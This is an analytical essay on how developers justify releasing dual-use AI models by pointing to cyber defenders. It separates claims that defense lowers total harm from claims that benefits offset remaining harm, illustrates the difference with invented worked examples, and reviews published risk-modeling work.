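# Defense as risk reduction and benefit as compensation in arguments for releasing AI models

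## The two claims inside a release argument

Companies that build advanced AI models decide who can use them, and when a model could help attackers, they often justify wider access by arguing that it also helps defenders. Most examples come from cybersecurity. A model that finds flaws in software can help a criminal break into a hospital's network, or help the hospital's software supplier fix the flaws first. A release is any step that widens access to such a model, from admitting a few vetted users to publishing its weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run the model on their own machines.

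A hypothetical developer who writes "We are releasing this model because it helps defenders" could be making either of two claims, and may well mean both. The risk-reduction claim is that defensive use of AI lowers the expected harm from the release, because defenders will use the model to repair flaws and some break-ins will then fail. The offset claim is that the benefits of the release, such as time saved for security teams and a better product for customers, justify accepting the harm that remains.

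### The claims as inequalities

Both claims refer to expected harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply the probability of each possible harmful event by its damage and add up the results. Suppose an analyst does this for all damage from cyberattacks over the coming year, whatever tools the attackers use. The argument then depends on four quantities.

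| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H₀ | The baseline: expected harm under the alternative with which one compares the release |
| H₁ | Expected harm after the release, with the model's safeguards in place but no defender using the model |
| H₂ | The residual risk: expected harm after safeguards and outside defenses have had their effect |
| B | The benefits of the release over the same alternative, leaving out the harm it prevents |

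The risk-reduction claim is that defense makes total harm after a release (H₂) lower than it would be without defense (H₁). In its weak form, defense removes some of the harm that the release adds, but total harm stays above the no-release baseline (H₀ < H₂ < H₁). In its strong form, defense lowers total harm below that baseline (H₂ < H₀). In an example where expected damage is 100 without the release and 140 with the release but no defense, defense that reduces the damage to 120 supports only the weak claim. Defense that reduces it to 90 supports the strong claim.

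The offset claim is that B > H₂ − H₀. The right-hand side is the harm that the release adds after everything that reduces it has taken effect. Comparing B with the whole of H₂ would count attacks that would have happened without the release. If the strong risk-reduction claim is true, the right-hand side is negative, and the release is better than the alternative even if it brings no other benefit. If only the weak claim is true, the right-hand side is positive. A developer who can show only the weak claim has shown that the release does less damage than it might have done, but still needs a reason to release the model.

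The offset inequality also assumes that benefits and harms fit on one scale. Koessler and colleagues call weighing harms against benefits a normative trade-off, so better measurement alone will not settle it.

A break-in that defenders prevent belongs in H₂ and has to stay out of B, or the argument counts it twice. This is easy to get wrong because risk management standards define risk differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that the general standard, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. The safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, limits risk to the probability and severity of harm. Someone using the broader definition can describe a large benefit as an improvement in a release's risk even if there are no fewer attacks. Koessler and colleagues leave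 benefits out of the risk itself and consider them when choosing how much risk to accept.

Ziosi and colleagues also describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an organization may accept a risk if it has reduced risks elsewhere by at least as much. This is also compensation, even though it weighs one harm against another, because the accepted risk does not change. If a model helps prevent deaths from disease, the expected damage from cyberattacks remains the same.

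Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) drew this distinction in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, which took up the 2019 dispute among researchers over OpenAI's decision to hold back the full version of its language model GPT-2. Their framework assesses the "security value of disclosure", meaning whether publishing a piece of research raises or lowers the harm from its misuse. A positive security value corresponds to the strong risk-reduction claim. They deliberately left economic growth, scientific progress and similar benefits out of the framework. They added that those benefits might still outweigh the damage when publication makes misuse worse on balance, which is the offset claim.

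### One skill, two uses

Attackers and defenders do much the same work to find a software flaw. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, note that a capability that lets attackers discover vulnerabilities quickly also lets defenders find and patch them first. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) similarly states that offensive and defensive work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques.

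After discovering a flaw, an attacker writes an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, and runs it, while a defender writes a patch, tests it, ships it and waits for users to install it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this difference as a mathematical game. In the game, an exploit does damage in proportion to the share of systems that still lack the patch, so the defender's gain depends on coverage, the share of exposed systems that have the patch installed. Shipping the patch also lets an attacker find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program.

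A skill that attackers and defenders share need not help them equally either. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on attack and repair in five nonpublic software environments, which made it less likely that the models had already seen the answers. The models scored higher on repair than on attack in two environments and lower in three. Some repairs were shallow. In 92 of 524 test intervals, another exploit succeeded after the defender had stopped the first one, though the intervals were not independent, so the proportion is only a rough guide. The claim that a model helps defenders can therefore be true even if the model helps attackers more.

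### Who decides, and how wide access can go

The developer usually makes the release decision. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company that deploys a model necessarily accepts some level of risk, whether or not it has written down how much. Ziosi and colleagues describe the decision as settling whether, how and under what conditions a system becomes available, and they note that some regulatory frameworks require companies to give their reasons.

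Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sets out six levels of access:

- fully closed
- gradual or staged access
- hosted access, for instance through a chat application
- access through the cloud or an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model
- downloadable access
- fully open

Making weights downloadable differs from the other steps because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, a developer cannot recall weights once they are public. They add that people who have the weights can remove the safeguards far more easily than users of a closed model can.

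Defender-only access, a release limited to vetted users who do defensive work, is near the closed end of the range of release options. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders an advantage through access, recommends it for the highest-risk capabilities under the name "Deny by Default". For medium-risk capabilities it proposes "Manage Access", with identity checks and fine-grained controls, and for lower-risk ones "Promote Access", which can include publishing the weights. Deny by Default keeps the model from many defenders who could use it, Manage Access is administratively and technically complex, and Promote Access also gives malicious users the model. The report also warns against denying the model to all defenders, since attackers may get similar capabilities from open models or by theft.

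The level of access affects the risk-reduction claim. In Landolt and colleagues' game, the defender's welfare depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities. Giving both sides the same model at the same time creates no gap and leaves the attacker with the shorter path, while giving it to defenders first gives them more time. Landolt and colleagues got their estimates of AI capability from a panel of language models, so their result supports the logic of a head start more strongly than it supports any particular length.

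### Choosing the baseline

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what would have happened without it, or H₂ − H₀ in the notation above. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made the term central to the debate over open weights. The paper defines it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. The value of H₀ depends on which alternative the analyst picks, so a developer can make a release look safer by picking a convenient one. An open model might add a good deal of risk compared with web search but very little compared with a closed model that anyone can already rent.

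*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning when it says that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. It also reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. A comparison made on the day of release can also go out of date, because later fine-tuning (further training by users) can weaken the model's protections.

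Two choices of baseline cause particular trouble. The first is to count what competitors will do anyway. If another company is about to publish a similar model, H₀ is already high and the release seems to add little. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this consideration because every developer could invoke it, and they ask instead what decision one would want the whole field to make. The second arises when a developer has already given defenders the model and now wants to give it to everyone. The baseline is then continued defender-only access, including the repairs that defenders make under it. According to Landolt and colleagues, Mozilla found and fixed 271 Firefox flaws with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its public release. Those fixes lower both H₀ and H₂, so they cannot count as a gain from opening the model to the public.

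### Safeguards and hardening

A safeguard is a measure on the model or on access to it, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use or checking users' identities. Hardening makes the systems that attackers target harder to attack, for example by finding and fixing their flaws. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to distinguish the two. It traces harm along a causal chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, an initial harm occurs and wider damage follows. Refusals and staged release act on development and spread. Adaptation, as the paper uses the term, takes the capability and its spread as given and acts on the later links. Hardening is mostly a form of what the paper calls defense, which makes an attack that uses AI fail or do less damage.

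Release texts often list safeguards and hardening together. One OpenAI post describes refusals and monitoring, and also Aardvark, an AI agent that scans code for vulnerabilities and proposes patches. The safeguards and the patches can both lower the residual risk, but only the patches are evidence for the risk-reduction claim, since H₁ already includes the effect of the safeguards. The post also announces a trusted access program for people who work on cyberdefense, which involves both, since vetting the users is a safeguard and the repairs they make are hardening.

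Even if safeguards worked so well that attackers gained nothing from the model, expected harm would only stay at H₀, the level without the release. Hardening can reduce the harm already included in H₀. For example, a patch on a hospital's server also stops attackers who use a rival company's model or no AI at all. The strong risk-reduction claim depends on this kind of defensive work.

### Different evidence, different decisions

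A developer making a risk-reduction claim has to show that defenders used the model, that their repairs reached the exposed systems, and that attacks did less damage as a result. A developer making an offset claim has to show what the benefits are worth and who receives them, and defend the judgment that they outweigh the added harm. Evidence for one claim is often useless for the other. For example, a survey of satisfied security teams may help establish B but leave H₂ unknown.

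The two claims can also lead to different decisions, especially when a rule contains a risk threshold, a level of expected harm above which the rule forbids release. Other industries have used such limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A threshold can apply to total expected harm or to the increase from a single release, and the choice matters over a series of releases. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" scenario in which small marginal risks accumulate. Ten releases that each raise expected harm by 5 percent, for example, together raise it by about 63 percent. The report therefore calls for a stable limit on tolerable risk before comparing marginal risks.

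A threshold rule sets a limit T on total expected harm and permits release only if H₂ ≤ T. Defense can bring a release within the limit by lowering H₂, and if T is above the baseline, the weak risk-reduction claim is sometimes enough. An offset claim cannot bring a release within the limit, because the condition does not include B. If the developer must instead weigh benefits against harm, an offset claim alone can justify release. Under a threshold rule, benefits can still influence the choice of T, but once T is fixed, a release whose residual risk exceeds it fails the test however large its benefits are.

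## Telling which claim an argument makes

To check a release argument against a risk threshold, a reader needs to know whether "it helps defenders" is a risk-reduction claim or an offset claim. The wording often doesn't make this clear. The reader can usually tell by naming the harm and its victims, tracing how the defensive use would affect that harm, naming the baseline, and then replacing the defensive benefit with an unrelated one of equal value to see whether the argument still works.

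### The procedure

"Cyber risk" is too broad a name for the harm. The risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) each specify an attacker, a target and a method, such as criminals who break into a small company through an internet-facing application and extort it. An argument also needs to name the victims, because the people who defend themselves with a model are often not the people attackers hit. For example, a release can help a bank's security team and still leave a school exposed. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) points out that a defender and a target need not be the same organization, and that smaller organizations cannot afford large or highly skilled security teams.

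The second step is to trace how the defensive use prevents or limits the harm. For example, a supplier uses the model to find a flaw and then writes a patch, hospitals install it, and a break-in fails. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish three ways of interrupting the chain from a capability to the damage it does. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, defense makes the attempt fail, and remedy limits the damage after an attempt succeeds. In one of their examples, spear phishing, a criminal sends an employee a tailored email to gain access to company files. The company can keep staff contact details away from criminals (avoidance), train staff to spot such emails (defense), or plant false documents so that stolen files mislead whoever buys them (remedy). If an argument mentions defenders but doesn't explain how their use of the model would prevent or limit the harm, it does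 not yet contain a risk-reduction claim.

An argument needs to name the harm exactly, because a payment to victims can reduce one harm and only compensate for another. Bernardi and colleagues list compensation schemes among the remedies for attacks on infrastructure, since these spread the cost, but they also note that a harm still occurs when it leads to more than adequate compensation. Ziosi and colleagues reserve "risk mitigation" for measures that make harm less likely or less severe, and exclude measures that only transfer or accept the risk. A payment to a hospital after an attack reduces the harm if the harm is the hospital's financial loss, but is compensation if the harm is the break-in or the cancelled operations.

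The third step is to write down the baseline, which is the alternative to the release. Kapoor and colleagues allow a comparison with the status quo or with a more restricted release, such as access through an API, but warn against assuming that the restricted version is safe. Koessler and colleagues add that the analyst should say whether the baseline includes current AI systems, and whether it includes the company's own. They also recommend stating the change in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 percent rise in shark attack deaths.

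The last step is the replacement test, in which the analyst replaces the defensive benefit with an unrelated benefit of equal value, such as a new cancer drug. If the argument still holds, it is an offset claim, because an offset claim requires only that B exceed H₂ − H₀, whatever B consists of. A risk-reduction claim no longer holds after the replacement, because it depends on what the benefit does. For example, a cancer drug doesn't make hospital servers less vulnerable, so it can't support the conclusion that fewer break-ins will succeed.

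The analyst should apply the test to the statement about harm, not to the final decision. Suppose a developer argues that a release is worthwhile because it will prevent more break-ins than it causes. If the benefit were a drug instead of prevented break-ins, the release might still seem worthwhile, especially to someone who thinks that only the net sum matters. But the release would no longer reduce break-ins, so the developer's original claim was about risk reduction. The test doesn't show whether that claim is true.

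### Five invented sentences

| Sentence | With a cancer drug in place of the defensive benefit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Suppliers of hospital software will use the model to fix flaws before criminals find them, so ransomware will close fewer hospitals next year than if we withheld it." | The drug fixes no flaws, and the conclusion fails. | Strong risk-reduction claim |
| "Defenders have had the model for two months, so opening it to everyone will do less damage than it would have done without that head start." | The drug gives nobody a head start, and the conclusion fails. | Weak risk-reduction claim |
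| "Some criminals will misuse the model, but the hours it saves security teams are worth far more than the damage." | The drug is worth as much as the hours, and the conclusion stands. | Offset claim |
| "The model is a breakthrough for defenders, and we believe that its benefits outweigh its risks." | "A breakthrough for cancer research" fits just as well. | Offset claim as written |
| "Attackers can already get everything this model offers from a rival's product." | There is no benefit to replace. | Neither claim |

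The sentence about hospital software names a harm, its victims, a path and a baseline. It could still be false, but a critic would know what to check. The head-start sentence compares the release with the same release without the head start, so it does not show whether opening the model is better than limiting it to the defenders who already have it.

The sentence about saved hours claims an offset, even though the beneficiaries are defenders. Security teams might spend those hours installing patches, and a developer who could show this would have part of a causal link between the saved hours and the harm. The "breakthrough" sentence is harder to classify, because a sympathetic reader will supply the missing link and read it as a promise of fewer attacks. The sentence about a rival's product concerns how little the release adds to the baseline and does not involve defense.

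### Hard cases

Some repairs stop attackers who never used the model. Suppose that the expected damage from cyberattacks is 100 without a release, and that defenders' fixes stop some attacks of every kind:

| | Damage |
|---|---|
| Expected damage without the release | 100 |
| Damage that attackers add by using the model | +40 |
| Damage from those added attacks that the fixes prevent | −10 |
| Damage from all other attacks that the fixes prevent | −45 |
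| Expected damage after the release | 85 |

If the claim is about all cyber harm, the release reduces risk in the strong sense, because damage falls from 100 to 85. Replacing the 45 with a medical advance of equal value would leave cyber damage at 130, so the claim would fail. If the claim is about the harm that the release causes, the 45 is an offset. Attackers who use the model still do 30 units of damage that would not otherwise have happened. The 45 units saved elsewhere do not lower that figure, and a medical advance worth 45 would support the argument equally well. Only the 10 counts as risk reduction on both readings.

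All cyber harm is the better subject for deciding whether a release leaves people safer, since the attackers' choice of tool makes no difference to a patient. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take this wider view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, noting that rewards for reporting flaws, better browsers and better patching made computer systems more resilient to attacks from any source. The narrower subject is right when a rule limits the harm that a developer's own model may cause. A developer may use either, but must not switch partway through, for example by subtracting the 45 from the 30 and announcing that the model poses no risk.

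The subject should be no wider than the kind of event and the victims named in the first step, even when a model reduces harm in one field and causes it in another. Suppose a model helps laboratories detect disease outbreaks sooner and also helps criminals write malware. Because both effects concern safety, a developer might say that the model lowers "overall risk". This is an offset claim, because detecting outbreaks sooner doesn't protect anyone from malware. If the subject were "all harm", the medical advance in the replacement test would also count as risk reduction, since it prevents deaths, and the two claims would be indistinguishable.

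Even within cybersecurity, a defense against one threat may do nothing about another. Patching a web browser, for example, does not protect someone from a scammer using a cloned voice. Kapoor and colleagues criticize writers on open models for often grouping cyber threats together, because finding flaws and creating malware need separate analyses. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and concluded that no single answer covers AI's effect on all of them.

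Defense can also arrive after the exposure. Suppose that a release adds 10 units of damage a month until patches reach most systems after six months, and that damage then runs 15 units a month below its old level. Total damage is 60 units above the baseline after six months and 30 below it after a year. The claim that the release reduces risk is therefore true over the year but false over the first six months. For people attacked before the patches arrive, the later reduction is a benefit to someone else. Late defense reduces only the harm that comes after it, so the earlier damage remains part of the residual risk. The argument should state the period it covers and include the months before the patches arrive.

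Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such gaps have occurred. When malware first spread across the internet, attackers had a large advantage over defenders for a time, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner recommends making the most of "adaptation buffers". *Helen Toner*, a podcast page from The Cognitive Revolution, defines these as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and wide access to it. Defenses put in place during the buffer do not have this timing problem. A remedy, by contrast, is meant to work after an attack. Bengio and colleagues give the example of offline backups, which let an organization rebuild its systems without paying a ransom. Such backups can shorten a hospital's closure but do not prevent the break-in.

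A company may also argue that revenue from the release will pay for safety work. By default this is an offset claim, since a donation of the same size would support the argument equally well. It becomes a risk-reduction claim if the money pays for identifiable work that lowers the named harm in the stated period, and if nobody would have paid for that work without the release. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a company that could have funded the work from its reserves has to include it in the baseline too, and so cannot attribute it to the release.

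Revenue also does not automatically fund defense. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks and have limited incentives to invest in resilience, the ability of society to withstand and recover from harm. They describe known spending on resilience as small compared with investment in AI. A resilience fund set up by Microsoft and OpenAI held $2 million, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but technical work on resilience is only one of the causes the pledge covers.

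The last hard case is learning from deployment. A developer may say that releasing a model now will make later models safer, because only real use reveals how people misuse it. This argument has some merit. Bernardi and colleagues list information about usage among the things a society needs to adapt, and suggest that staged release could provide chances to monitor use while access is still limited. But information lowers harm only after someone acts on it, and by then the first users have already been exposed. For the current release, the argument is mostly an offset, since people now bear risk so that people later will be safer. It is a claim about lower risk from the current release only if the developer can correct the same model before much of the damage happens. Even then, the correction may be a safeguard, such as a better filter, rather than hardening.

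This argument also depends on how wide the release is. A small group of users might teach the developer nearly as much as the whole public would, in which case learning is a reason only for the small release. The argument is weakest for models with downloadable weights. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers of open models do not, by default, see how people use their models, and Bengio and colleagues add that these developers cannot guarantee that users will adopt a fix.

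### Where defense entered the theory

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework of 2020 already counted defense when assessing the publication of research. Two papers of 2024 gave it a more definite place in the assessment of AI models. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for judging the misuse risk of an open model:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
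3. Describe the defenses that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk.
5. Judge how easily people can defend against the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Defenses enter the framework of Kapoor and colleagues at two points. Those that exist whether or not the model is released are part of the baseline. New defenses, including those the open model makes possible, belong to the fifth step, and so does the risk-reduction claim. The offset claim has no place in the framework because, as Kapoor and colleagues say, it provides no way to weigh the benefits of openness against the marginal risk and is therefore not a complete basis for release decisions.

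Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to software that finds flaws automatically. Attackers and defenders had long used fuzzers, programs that feed unusual inputs to other software until something breaks, and researchers had shown that language models could extend the coverage of a popular one. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. They made that judgment in February 2024, when they knew of no attacker who had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open model. Bengio and colleagues have since reported growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks, so the judgment should be checked against newer evidence, even if the six steps remain useful.

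Bernardi and colleagues compare adapting to AI with adapting to climate change, as opposed to cutting emissions. Their framework assumes that a capability will spread, so it shows how to make a release less harmful, but not whether to release the model. Under this framework, a society could also adapt well without help from the released model, for instance because a government paid for better backups. A fall in harm after a release therefore does not by itself show that the release caused it.

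Later work on marginal risk has mostly been about the baseline. Several companies' safety frameworks measure a model's risk against competitors' models, a practice Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. They doubt that total risk stays level when one company relaxes its safeguards to match another. Some harms grow with the number of users, and people can combine two models with different strengths to do more damage than they could with either alone. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept lower safety because a competitor had caused more deaths.

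*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and reports that developers do not consistently say which they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against measuring each model against existing ones because, as in the "boiling frog" scenario, small increases in risk can add up unnoticed. The choice of baseline can also determine whether a risk-reduction claim is true. If expected damage was 100 in 2023, is 130 now and would be 125 after a release, the strong claim is true against today's baseline but false against that of 2023. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses a baseline with no significant use of AI and defines marginal risk as the risk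 added when every attacker in the scenario uses AI fully. To credit defensive AI, an analyst would have to add a separate term.

Work on adaptation has moved toward measuring it and examining companies' role in it. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) builds partly on Bernardi and colleagues and proposes indicators of how well a country could withstand harm from AI, such as the rate at which its organizations install patches. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends that framework to AI agents and to what companies contribute. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), on open weights, adds a condition relevant to release arguments, that society's preparation should reinforce the governance of advanced AI rather than replace it.

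Gandhi and colleagues tried their indicators on Australia. They found no cybersecurity index with usable detail, and they could not say whether Australia's defenses were adequate because they had no ideal level or scores from other countries for comparison. They had also considered defining a country's vulnerability as the harm it would suffer if society made no meaningful response. They thought this definition was analytically precise but dropped it because it would be difficult to put into practice. The harm it describes is close to H₁, the harm after a release if no defender uses the model. An analyst needs H₁ to say how much harm defense has removed.

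## Calculating the harm that remains after defense

An argument can name its harm, its victims and its baseline and still say nothing about the amounts involved. A short formula shows when defense only limits the damage from a release and when it brings total harm below its old level:

H = H₀ × u × (1 − c × e)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | Expected harm per year under the policy in question |
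| H₀ | The baseline: expected harm per year without the release |
| u | The factor by which the model, with its safeguards in place, raises the number of successful attacks |
| c | Coverage: the share of exposed systems that have the defensive improvement |
| e | The share of attacks that a fix stops on a system that has it |

After a general release, H is the residual risk, H₂. If nobody uses the model for defense, c is zero and H equals H₀ × u, which is H₁. The formula treats all successful attacks as equally damaging, so 40 percent more successful attacks cause 40 percent more damage. Safeguards lower u, and hardening raises c or e. An analyst should count only the hardening that defenders would not have done without the release, because H₀ already accounts for the rest.

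Any working fix on any exposed system makes c × e greater than zero, which is enough for at least the weak risk-reduction claim. The strong claim requires H < H₀. Dividing both sides by H₀ gives u × (1 − c × e) < 1, and rearranging gives the break-even condition:

c × e > 1 − 1/u

| u | c × e must exceed | Coverage must exceed, if e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 15% |
| 1.2 | 17% | 28% |
| 1.4 | 29% | 48% |
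| 2 | 50% | 83% |
| 3 | 67% | Impossible |

Coverage cannot exceed 100 percent, so a fix that stops 60 percent of attacks can support the strong claim only if u is below 2.5. If the model helps attackers more than that, defenders need better fixes as well as more installations.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that cyberattacks do $1,000 million of damage a year without the release, that a general release raises successful attacks by 40 percent, and that each fix stops 60 percent of attacks on the systems that have it. All amounts below are in millions of dollars a year.

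| Policy | u | Coverage | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 1 | 0% | 1,000 |
| General release, no defensive use | 1.4 | 0% | 1,400 |
| General release, low coverage | 1.4 | 30% | 1,148 |
| General release, higher coverage | 1.4 | 50% | 980 |
| Defender-only access | 1 | 30% | 820 |

At 30 percent coverage, fixes prevent 252 of damage, but the release still adds 148 to the baseline, so only the weak claim is true. At 50 percent coverage, fixes prevent 420 and total harm falls to 980, just low enough to make the strong claim true. If u were 1.45 instead of 1.4, or e were 0.55 instead of 0.6, total harm would be 1,015 and the strong claim would be false. A developer would have to know these quantities quite precisely to be confident of such a small reduction.

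Defender-only access does better than either version of the general release. Fewer defenders have the model, so coverage is only 30 percent, but attackers get no help from it and harm falls to 820. A developer can truthfully say that the general release reduces harm by 20 compared with no release, but it results in 160 more harm than defender-only access. General release would need about 69 percent coverage to match defender-only access. The comparison assumes that no vetted user misuses or leaks the model, either of which would raise u for defender-only access too.

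Suppose that general release also brings benefits worth 300 that defender-only access does not, such as better products for ordinary customers. These benefits exceed the additional harm of 160, so general release is better by 140. The decision rests on the offset claim, even though the strong risk-reduction claim is true against the no-release baseline. Defense still affects the result, because at 30 percent coverage the additional harm would be 328, which exceeds the benefits. The two are equal at a coverage of one third. A rule limiting total harm to 900, however, would allow defender-only access but not general release.

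### Who bears the harm

The total of 980 reflects a large gain for some people and a large loss for others. If each half of the exposed systems suffered 500 of harm before the release, harm falls to 280 in the protected half and rises to 700 in the unprotected half. The net reduction of 20 is a gain of 220 minus a loss of 200.

Dividing the systems by when they get the fix shows how general release compares with defender-only access:

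| Systems, by share of baseline harm | No release | Defender-only access | General release, 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected under both policies (30%) | 300 | 120 | 168 |
| Protected only under general release (20%) | 200 | 200 | 112 |
| Never protected (50%) | 500 | 500 | 700 |
| All | 1,000 | 820 | 980 |

Defender-only access leaves nobody worse off than before. General release benefits the 20 percent who would otherwise have gone without the fix, but it harms everyone else relative to defender-only access, including organizations that already had the fix. Higher coverage would leave fewer organizations unprotected, but the expected harm to each of those would be 1.4 times the old level however high coverage is. Calculating total harm cannot settle the ethical question of whether gains to one group can justify losses to another.

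An analyst also has to weight coverage by expected damage, because some systems are much more exposed than others. If the protected half of systems accounted for only 30 percent of expected damage, total harm would be 1,148 rather than 980. This could easily happen if large companies with good security teams installed the fixes and small hospitals did not.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The formula assumes that attackers give up when a fix stops them. Some will look for an unprotected system instead. If m is the share of prevented damage that reappears elsewhere, the formula becomes:

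H = H₀ × u × [1 − c × e × (1 − m)]

In the example with 50 percent coverage, fixes prevent 420 of damage. If attackers shift a quarter of that damage to the unprotected half, harm there rises from 700 to 805 and the total rises to 1,085. Even a 5 percent shift would make the strong claim false. Landolt and colleagues' release game does not include this shift. Fixes could also help unprotected organizations by making crime less profitable, so that some attackers quit.

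The formula can also estimate the added harm from late fixes. Suppose coverage rises evenly from zero to 50 percent during the first year. Average coverage that year is 25 percent, and harm is 1,190, which is 190 above the baseline. If coverage then stays at 50 percent, harm in each later year is 20 below the baseline, so it takes another nine and a half years to offset the first year's extra harm. Newer models would probably have changed every number in the calculation by then.

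Averages can also hide rare, very large losses. Suppose the baseline of 1,000 consists of 900 in routine damage and a 1 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe causing 10,000 in damage, which adds 100 to the expected total. The release makes both kinds of attack 40 percent more frequent. Fixes at 50 percent coverage reduce routine damage to 882, but suppose they do nothing against the catastrophe because it would exploit a flaw nobody has found. Expected damage from the catastrophe rises to 140, bringing the total to 1,022. In more than 98 years out of 100, people would see damage fall from 900 to 882 and might conclude that the release had made them safer, although expected harm had risen. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would rise from about 10 percent to about 13 percent.

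*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that rare disasters probably account for much of the expected harm from attacks. It suggests modeling those losses separately and notes that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a given amount. A developer who reports only a change in expected harm leaves out that probability.

### Where published models put defense and benefits

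Researchers have built more detailed models of several parts of this calculation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates how much AI helps attackers in nine scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method in full. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) estimates how far safeguards limit that help. Landolt and colleagues compare ways of timing a release, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four release policies, including two kinds of open-weight release.

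| Model | Where defense enters | Where benefits enter |
|---|---|---|
| *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* | Existing defenses affect the baseline; new defenses do not appear | Nowhere |
| Clymer and colleagues | Safeguards lengthen an attack; hardening is outside the example but could lower damage or the chance of success | Nowhere |
| Landolt and colleagues | Patches reduce the damage from a flaw as coverage grows | Only as a cost of delaying public release |
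| Commey | Inside harm, by narrowing the gap between attackers' and defenders' capabilities | In a separate term |

### Estimating how much the model helps attackers

Murray and colleagues define risk as the product of how often someone starts an attack, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm it does. For deliberate misuse, they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. The factor u is then the product of the changes in these four quantities. For example, if a model brought 10 percent more attackers, 10 percent more attempts by each, a 10 percent higher chance of success and 5 percent more damage per success, u would be about 1.4. Modest increases in each quantity can therefore require a great deal of defense to offset. Defense could act on separate quantities, since a patch lowers the chance of success and a good backup lowers the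 damage.

The baselines in the cyber-risk models rest on incident data and reports from roughly the previous two to three years. To check whether expert review would catch errors in such baselines, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer.

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers chose tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks and ranked them by difficulty. For each task, they asked how each part of the risk would change if that task were the hardest an AI system could do. Nine human experts answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model to play different experts.

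Seven of the nine scenarios showed higher expected losses with the AI systems of late 2025, and the largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs. No single part of the risk accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. In the scenario both groups assessed, the human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than the language model did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Such large disagreement makes it hard to defend a strong risk-reduction claim that would fail if u were 1.45 instead of 1.4. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

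Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Defense did not cause these declines, so they do not support a risk-reduction claim. The language model predicted that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Its ranges were also narrower and more symmetric than those in the baseline estimates, which lowered the averages.

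These models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's capabilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by modifying an open model. They leave out new defenses because the researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Their results therefore come closest to estimating u for an AI system without safeguards, with c set to zero. The scenarios are also narrow, and the researchers note that estimating the change in total cyber risk would require many more.

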